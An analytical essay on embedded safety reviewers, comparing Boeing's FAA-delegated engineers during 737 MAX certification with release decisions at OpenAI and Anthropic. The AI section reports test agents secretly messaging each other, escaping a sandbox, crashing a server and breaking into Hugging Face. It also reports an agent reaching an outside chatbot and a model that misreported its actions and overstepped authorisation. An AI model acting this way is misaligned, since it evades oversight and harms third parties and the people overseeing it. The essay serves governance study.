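Congress first allowed this kind of delegation in the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, either company employees or independent consultants, who each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a company and the company appoints the reviewers.

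Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing chose about 1,500 "authorized representatives", with little involvement from the FAA, and managed them as ordinary staff. The FAA office that oversaw them had 42 to 45 employees, including about 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. The representatives communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers. This spared the agency many routine questions, but an international team that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA found that it also prevented representatives from raising concerns freely.

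An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees under the older system knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, because the FAA seldom removed anyone. In one case, the FAA refused to renew a designee's appointment more than three years after it first had concerns.

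### What the representatives knew about the 737 MAX

The FAA intended companies to certify well-understood, low-risk designs, while it kept control of anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for MCAS, new flight-control software, but later delegated those too.

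MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions on which representatives knew something important and did not tell the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A representative approved a plan to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later wrote to the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, and did not mention the plan to describe it differently to outsiders.

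In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of this between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, another representative asked whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing investigated, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Someone also asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, but colleagues largely dismissed the question. In 2017 a representative knew that a light meant to warn when sensor readings disagreed did not work on most of the new aircraft, and did not report it.

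At least two of these engineers noticed a danger but raised it only with colleagues, who explained it away. The committee documents no threat or bonus in these cases that would explain why the engineers did not tell the FAA. It blames a narrow view of compliance, in which a hazard that broke no written requirement was not a matter for the regulator. This view is close to a shared rationale, though the FAA had partly adopted it too. According to the committee, years of excellent safety figures had led both Boeing and the FAA to treat compliance as if it were safety.

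The FAA also missed information it already had. In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft, but did not tell the FAA office that oversaw its representatives. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the redesign because it affected their flights, but they didn't tell other FAA offices. One representative had complained the month before the redesign that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

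The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, and they harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a conclusion consistent with the committee's but milder in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. If so, following the existing rules more strictly would not have been enough.

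### The survey of November 2016

Better evidence of pressure comes from Boeing's survey of its own representatives in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. More than 520 people answered, and a whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee.

Of these, 39% reported undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. The committee sometimes writes that they experienced undue pressure and sometimes, more cautiously, that they "perceived potential undue pressure". Separately, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents named heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role as causes of the pressure, since the same person might be both Boeing's technical expert on a system and the FAA's representative for approving it.

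If Boeing had about 1,500 representatives at the time, roughly a third of them answered the survey. People who had felt pressure may have been more willing to answer, or more afraid to. Even if none of those who didn't answer had felt pressure, about 200 representatives had, or 14% of the total. The survey did not measure how often engineers under pressure approved something unsafe, and nothing in it is specifically about MCAS.

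Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. An employee can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it, so this is compatible with the other figures. He accepted that the company faced competitive pressure every day but said this pressure never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response to the survey and agreed with it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme knew of the survey and did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

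The FAA had already tried to remedy this through a settlement that took effect in January 2016, which required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation programme to stop advocating for the company. The survey came ten months later, so the remedy had either not reached the engineers below them or not had time to work. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure (Claims Journal, 2020).

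### The 2020 law and the new reporting lines

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed the position of the representatives, whom the FAA now calls unit members.

The Act makes it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA. The FAA can fine the supervisor for each violation, and representatives must report interference promptly, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the provision, *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. The duty to report may give some protection to engineers who don't want to look disloyal, because they can say the law required them to report.

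FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* defines interference in two parts. The first covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to influence the representative improperly. A manager who shouts at an engineer for withholding an approval probably breaks the law, but one who quietly gives the engineer a poor pay rise probably doesn't, unless somebody can show that it was meant as punishment. The second, broader part covers company duties that conflict with the work for the FAA, so it might apply to the dual role that respondents complained about in 2016.

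The FAA also gained a say in appointments. For representatives selected since January 2022, the company chooses a candidate and submits evidence of their qualifications, and the FAA has 30 days to approve or refuse, according to PolicyRisk's *Approval of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. This lets the agency reject unqualified candidates, but it does less to stop a company from picking engineers who are unlikely to challenge it, since they may be well qualified. A further law in 2024 added ethics training.

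In 2019 Boeing began moving its engineers under a chief engineer who reports to the chief executive. In 2021 it separated the administration of its representatives from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives with concerns about their work.

| | Individual designees | Boeing's unit during the MAX certification | Boeing's unit since 2022 |
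|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement | Boeing, but the FAA must approve new members |
| Who pays them | The manufacturer, or clients in the case of consultants | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who supervises their work for the FAA | An FAA contact | Boeing managers | A separate group within Boeing, at least formally |

### The expert panel of 2024

The Act also ordered a panel of experts, including NASA specialists and FAA staff, to check whether any of this was working. Over a year, the panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, appeared in February 2024.

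The panel found that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking it uses to decide whom to lay off first. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't asked for a change. Judged by effective challenge, the standard that American bank supervisors use, Boeing had made the representatives more independent but hadn't fully dealt with their incentives.

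Part of the reorganisation existed only "on paper". Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor who set an engineer's pay also took part in the yearly audit of the work that engineer did on the FAA's behalf. The panel wanted Boeing and the FAA to consider removing these supervisors from the audits.

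When the panel asked Boeing for figures on how well its measures worked, Boeing supplied none, and some members concluded that it was not monitoring the results. The panel did not repeat the 2016 survey question, so its report does not show whether fewer than 39% of representatives now feel undue pressure. The interviews are also weaker evidence because some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

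After MCAS, the House committee wanted representatives to take any worry straight to the FAA, whether or not a rule required it. One of the panel's recommendations is in tension with this. The panel found that FAA staff sometimes asked representatives about matters beyond their delegated work, such as problems with suppliers, and advised the agency to stop. If representatives act as informants for the FAA, colleagues may stop talking to them, and the panel found that some engineers were already reluctant to talk to each other about compliance. But if representatives report only on delegated tasks, they would again have no duty to mention something like the ten-second test. The duty could instead fall on the company, as it does under the 2020 Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system like MCAS works and can fail.

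The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

The inspector general has been less sure that the FAA can judge the results. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the 2021 audit, but the inspector general warned that its oversight might still miss serious risks in Boeing's delegated work, despite new steps against undue pressure. The inspector general concluded that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). A later audit, described by HSToday, covered the FAA's risk assessments after the crashes and the MAX's return to service, so it provides little evidence on whether representatives had become more independent.

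In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among them, it alleged that an employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not comply. The allegation suggests that a representative who recognised a problem could still face pressure to overlook it almost three years after Congress banned such interference, though one case can't show how common this is.

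### What the FAA gave back

Boeing kept most of its delegated authority after the crashes, but the FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in 2022. Each new aircraft needs its own certificate, confirming that it is safe to operate, before an airline can use it.

The FAA (2025) renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025. From 29 September, it let Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026, it announced that Boeing could certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. The FAA (2026) based this decision on eight months of "comparable production quality findings" from Boeing and FAA inspectors. It still inspects the factories and audits Boeing's production system. The decision matters commercially because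 Boeing needs to deliver aircraft faster (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026).

Alternating weeks make a good test of an embedded reviewer because the same factories built the same models throughout, and the main difference was who employed the person issuing the certificate. Few of the companies discussed so far have allowed a similar test. The result is encouraging for Boeing, but the FAA's announcement gives no figures, and a comparison like this can miss a lot.

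Suppose each side certified 200 aircraft, and 20 in each group had a fault that a careful inspector would find. FAA inspectors find all 20, while Boeing's representatives find only 14. If both sides were equally careful, chance alone would put Boeing's count at least six behind about one time in six. An official could therefore reasonably call 20 and 14 comparable, even though Boeing's representatives had missed 30% of the faults. The comparison would be more precise if inspectors recorded many findings on each aircraft, and the FAA may well have had such records.

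Boeing's staff also knew they were being evaluated and that FAA inspectors were watching the production line, so they may have been more careful than they will be in 2028. Blind re-checks of a random sample of the aircraft they pass would show whether they become less careful.

The trial covered inspections of finished aircraft against an approved design, whereas the failures over MCAS concerned the design itself, where engineers had to judge how pilots would react to something new. The forensic experts in the Murrie experiment favoured their side more when the task left more room for judgement, so good results in inspecting aircraft may not carry over to approving designs.

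### The case for delegation

The FAA delegates partly because it has too few people to do the approvals itself. If each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent a fifth of their time on approvals (a fraction invented for illustration), the work would fill 300 full-time posts, but the FAA's Boeing office had only about 24 engineers. Hiring hundreds more would be expensive, and many of the best candidates already work for Boeing. The 2024 panel found that both Boeing and the FAA were losing experienced staff and struggling to replace them.

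The other reason to delegate is knowledge. An engineer who has spent ten years on one company's flight controls will notice things that a visiting official would not. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason, and the FAA has done so for more than half a century. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when Boeing's engineers were certifying much of their own work. That record is impressive, but it also reflects better pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, and it excludes the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

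If the FAA took the work back, its reviewers would not necessarily be independent either. The House committee found that senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of all the staff surveyed replied. One respondent wrote that meetings with Boeing felt "like we are showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The 2024 panel heard of cases in which FAA managers overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's own representatives by making agreements with Boeing. In those cases the embedded reviewers had apparently been stricter than the regulator. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing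 had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

Unions representing FAA staff opposed further delegation in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They argued that expecting a company under financial pressure to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature". They also doubted that later audits would catch what a second reviewer had missed during certification. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but the MAX case supported their second point, because the FAA learned too late how MCAS worked.

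In any field where most of the experts work for the companies, a regulator will probably have to use some of them. A rule that forbids this may only produce reviewers who don't understand what they are approving. But as a regulator delegates work, it loses the knowledge it needs to supervise that work. The international team suspected that FAA engineers lacked the technical insight to assess parts of the MAX because they had not been involved in the work. A regulator that delegates more each year will find it harder to tell which tasks it should have kept, and will have a better argument for delegating those too.

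The FAA also depends on the company to say what is new. It meant to review novel systems itself, but Boeing described MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an old one. Meta's product teams have a similar power when they fill in their questionnaires, and so do AI developers when they tell an auditor which parts of a model have changed. A regulator with only two dozen engineers could assign some of them to examine a few systems that the company has classed as routine, in full and without warning. If the FAA had chosen MCAS for such a check in 2016, its engineers could have asked for the simulator results that Boeing's representatives had already seen.

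## Who can stop a model release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, largely decide for themselves whether a new AI model is safe enough to release. Boeing, by contrast, can't sell an airliner until the FAA has approved its design. Before a launch, staff at the AI companies test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it ignores limits people have set for it. A bad result can delay the launch, which costs revenue and may let a competitor get ahead, so the companies usually prefer to launch promptly.

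### OpenAI's chain of approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two danger levels for abilities such as hacking. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing it. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI's head of preparedness leads the risk assessments. When OpenAI advertised the job, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this person would run capability tests and set risk thresholds in the Safety Systems department. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

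The advisory group can therefore influence a release but not stop it, much like the privacy experts at Meta. Its members are more senior than most reviewers in the earlier cases, which should help them be heard. Their seniority also means some may run departments that want the model to launch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds reviews at earlier points. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes three stages in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Researchers first train and test a model in a sealed environment, then employees use it for real work, and finally the public gets access. Before each move, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. The advisory group may examine these decisions, but apparently doesn't have to examine all of them.

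The move from research to staff use deserves its own review, because the model then gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before staff get access, it tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. The users at this stage are the reviewers' own colleagues, who may be impatient for a better tool.

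In July 2026, OpenAI described returning a model to staff use after it had taken actions its users did not want. A new monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could resume the work if they judged the alert a false alarm. This meant that the person reviewing the alert also wanted the work finished.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any training run of this kind on its most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are still partly a plan.

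A safety case could help a reviewer, because developers have to state assumptions that a critic can attack. But the people who want to continue training also write the argument for continuing. Boeing produced safety assessments for MCAS, and those assessments didn't lead anyone to stop it.

### GPT-4o and the old exit terms

Outsiders distrust OpenAI's internal reviews because of its earlier record. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, launched that May, into one week. According to anonymous employees, OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

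The report suggests that the launch date determined how long testers had to examine GPT-4o, though it doesn't establish that the model was dangerous. Setting the testing time this way can weaken a review even if no manager asks a tester to approve something unsafe, because testers will find less in a week than in a month.

Staff who disagreed also had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the promise.

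Such a threat can work without being carried out, as European regulators recognised in their guidance on data protection officers. It also affects current employees, since a reviewer who expects to leave one day has to consider what they might lose by objecting.

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. It said it had never tied the clauses to vested equity and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

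### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, has tracked whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can require further safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

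The committee can stop a release, at least on paper, and it has used its power to delay. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best public evidence that oversight at OpenAI can slow a launch, and Not For Private Gain, although critical of the company, counts it as compliance.

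The testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. If management was already inclined to wait, it would have had no reason to resist the committee's requests. A launch that Altman wanted and the committee opposed would be a harder test, but no such case is public.

The committee has several weaknesses as a reviewer. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026, and by September it had not named one. Two directors who joined in July serve on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff, so they probably depend on the company to tell them what has gone wrong.

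The Foundation also gains when the company does well. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, and it plans to use that wealth to fund medical research and other charitable work. The mission rule forbids company directors to consider shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions, but it can't stop a director from sincerely believing that a launch serves both the mission and the charity. Moore and colleagues' theory of moral seduction describes this kind of belief.

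The scope of the committee's authority is also uncertain. Its approval right is in a contract that OpenAI has not published, and the company hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The right might cover the start of a large training run, or only the release that follows.

### What stopped OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop a dangerous test in the early summer of 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed as early as May that agents from separate tests were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, responders connected suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three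 days later.

Agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

In the worked illustration's terms, staff noticed the facts but did not count them as a reason to stop. Nothing public suggests they feared for their jobs. One employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so the warning signs may have come to seem normal. The same happened at Boeing with hazards that broke no written requirement.

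After the attack, OpenAI stopped work several times.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research use of its strongest models where they could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face |
| August | A form of training called reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | The attack, and early signs that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking |
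| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot |
| 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than the previous model on two tests |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause. Besides stopping some training for two weeks, the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also rebuilt its research systems at what it called great cost, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Because these steps were expensive, they are good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up speed for safety. The paper uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell whether a reviewer, the board committee or Altman called the halt.

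The August pause was a response to early signs about Astra as well as to an accident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Given the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that month with added safeguards.

The September pause followed a real but small escape. An agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, the safety, security and research teams should pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That deadline applied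 to the most serious alerts, and this may not have been one.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. The 30-minute rule may help more because, when nobody is sure, colleagues have to show that it is safe to continue, whereas without the rule a worried employee has to persuade them to stop. Staying silent therefore no longer helps keep the company on schedule.

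OpenAI also stops some work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The decision to stop therefore doesn't depend on people who might hesitate, though they still decide when to restart.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's internal reviewers had their clearest success on 28 September, when the company held back a model that had not harmed anyone. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the actions a user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns before the decision, according to *OpenAI delays latest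 model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

The researchers saw a problem, regarded it as one, objected and prevailed, so all four steps in the illustration worked. But the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training a week earlier, Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month. Holding back a fourth would have hurt the business less than holding back its only new product while a rival was gaining customers.

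Outside researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but some objected to how the company made it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training the model to do better on the two tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. Reviewers who see better scores may then approve the next version too readily, particularly if everyone around them is waiting for it.

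### Anthropic's policy and the officer who runs it

Anthropic manages the most serious risks through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of every revision. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, though the tracking site ConductAtlas (2026) has recorded a text dated 14 August.

Anthropic's staff write Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the models the company has released. Under version 2 of the policy, which applied until February 2026, staff also wrote a report on each new model's dangerous abilities. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision on what the model was capable of and whether to release it. The 2026 rewrite appears to leave the same two people in charge.

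In October 2024 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the officer's job. He has the competence and influence that effective challenge requires. His incentives are a problem, because he helps direct the research that produces the models and owns part of the company that sells them. The reasoning in *X-FAB Dresden*, on data protection officers with a second role, suggests that someone who reviews a model's risks should not also help decide what the company builds.

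Anthropic could keep a powerful officer and give a second person, with no role in research, the right to block a release. A junior officer with no shares would be more independent, but the company could fairly object that such an officer would be easier to ignore. Meta's reviewers lacked authority, and Boeing's engineers often raised concerns only with each other.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let employees report possible violations to the officer anonymously, which would be awkward if the report concerned a release the officer had approved. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its separate policy on reporting and retaliation, adding more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Asking a question takes less courage than making an accusation, so problems could come to light earlier. The public log doesn't show how many reports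 employees have made or what happened to them.

### Lapses that Anthropic found in its own tests

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

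The missing techniques could matter more than the late tests. One of them, best-of-N, gives a model many attempts at a task and counts the best one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success in 20 attempts = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A tester who allows only one attempt would probably see a failure on a task where a criminal who kept trying would probably succeed. Anthropic said it had recorded the gap in its internal report and thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model.

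Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, because nobody outside the company could have found them. But it was judging its own mistakes, and some of its remedies relaxed the rule. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. The change may be sensible, but it is also what one would expect from reviewers who share the company's view of what is reasonable.

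On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the definition of a security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with advanced skills and access. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. The timing doesn't prove that the launch led to the change, but a reviewer who wanted stronger protection against insiders could no longer cite the policy.

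The tests have also become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. If more room for judgement leads Anthropic's reviewers to favour their own side, as it did the forensic experts in the Murrie experiment, their independence matters more with each new model.

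### Promises to pause

Anthropic changed its most important commitment in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 replaced this with public safety goals, regular Risk Reports and more conditional promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

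Kaplan told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its rivals carried on. If a careful developer stops, a careless one that continues may end up with the most capable model and the most influence over the rules. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It later clarified that it is still free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

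Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, read an early draft and told Time that the change suggested Anthropic was moving into triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the greater openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

The change also gives an employee who wants to stop a release much less support. Under the old policy, that person could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard and say that the company had promised to pause. Now the company is free to pause but not obliged to, so the employee has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise, and competition is an accepted argument against it.

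OpenAI has loosened its commitments too. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also intended to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical before doing so. The company had announced in August that it would update the framework, and it applied stricter security to Astra in the meantime.

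OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to satisfy California and EU law, is also disputed. It mainly covers models OpenAI has released to outsiders, along with some internal uses where a model might get around human oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the older framework. OpenAI says the older framework has a different purpose, which includes advancing the science of managing severe risks. But if only the new framework carries legal penalties, colleagues may treat the older one as advice when a reviewer relies on it.

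### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Existing trustees choose new ones, so neither the chief executive nor the investors can appoint people who agree with them. The trustees have better incentives than the members of OpenAI's committee, because most of those members also serve on the board of the company they oversee.

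OpenAI's committee seems to have more influence than Anthropic's trust because it can halt a release directly. Nothing in Anthropic's log gives the trust such a veto. A trustee who opposed a launch would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones decided differently. The threat of being replaced may give directors a reason to listen, but replacing them is a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

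The trust gained some useful powers in April 2026 under version 3.2. It can request an external review of a Risk Report, with reviewers selected by Anthropic subject to the trust's approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The approval right addresses the weakness Moore and colleagues saw in auditing, where companies choose their own auditors, though Anthropic still proposes the names.

Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic included this rule in case the experiment went badly. The trust's powers would therefore be least secure in a dispute between the trustees and nearly all the investors, such as one over a very profitable model.

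### What people gain from a launch

Both companies pay employees partly in equity, so testers and the managers above them generally gain when a launch raises the company's value. Altman received no shares in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, though the company's success still brings him influence. Anthropic's co-founders own large stakes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge reduces their personal gain, but a founder who hopes to fund good causes still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

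Equity also gives a reviewer a reason to fear a disaster, since an accident could ruin the company. An invented example shows how the two effects compare. A reviewer owns $2 million of shares. Delaying a launch would reduce their value by 3%, or $60,000, while a serious accident would halve it, costing $1 million. Launching now pays better unless it raises the chance of an accident by more than

3% ÷ 50% = 6 percentage points.

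If launching raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, the reviewer's expected loss is only $20,000, so the reviewer is financially better off approving. But that added risk could be unacceptable to the public, whose losses aren't included in the calculation.

The size of the holding cancels out of the formula, so someone with $20,000 of shares has the same break-even point as someone with $2 million. But the smaller shareholder has only $600 at stake in the delay and can more easily disregard it. Reducing a reviewer's equity therefore helps even if the remaining shares are no more sensitive to public harm. The LessWrong post mentioned earlier proposed paying reviewers in cash, which would remove this pressure, though they would still depend on the company for their jobs.

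| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment | Preparedness staff | Company staff, in Risk Reports |
| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Employees, with external reviewers for some reports |
| Who decides on a release | Senior management | Apparently the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else can stop it | Safety and Security Committee | The board, which the trust can influence by electing directors |
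| Financial interest of the top overseer | The Foundation owns a stake of nearly $200 billion | Trustees own no shares |

At both companies, the people with the most technical knowledge hold equity, and those with the least financial interest have the least direct access to the test results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company has begun to bring in outside assessors. They could narrow this gap if they report to the committee as well as to management.

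### Decisions that leave no public record

Kolter's two formal delays are almost the only published figure on how often an overseer at either company has held up a model. OpenAI has not disclosed how often management rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, or how often a model failed the review before staff use. Anthropic has not published comparable numbers for its officer, its board or its trust.

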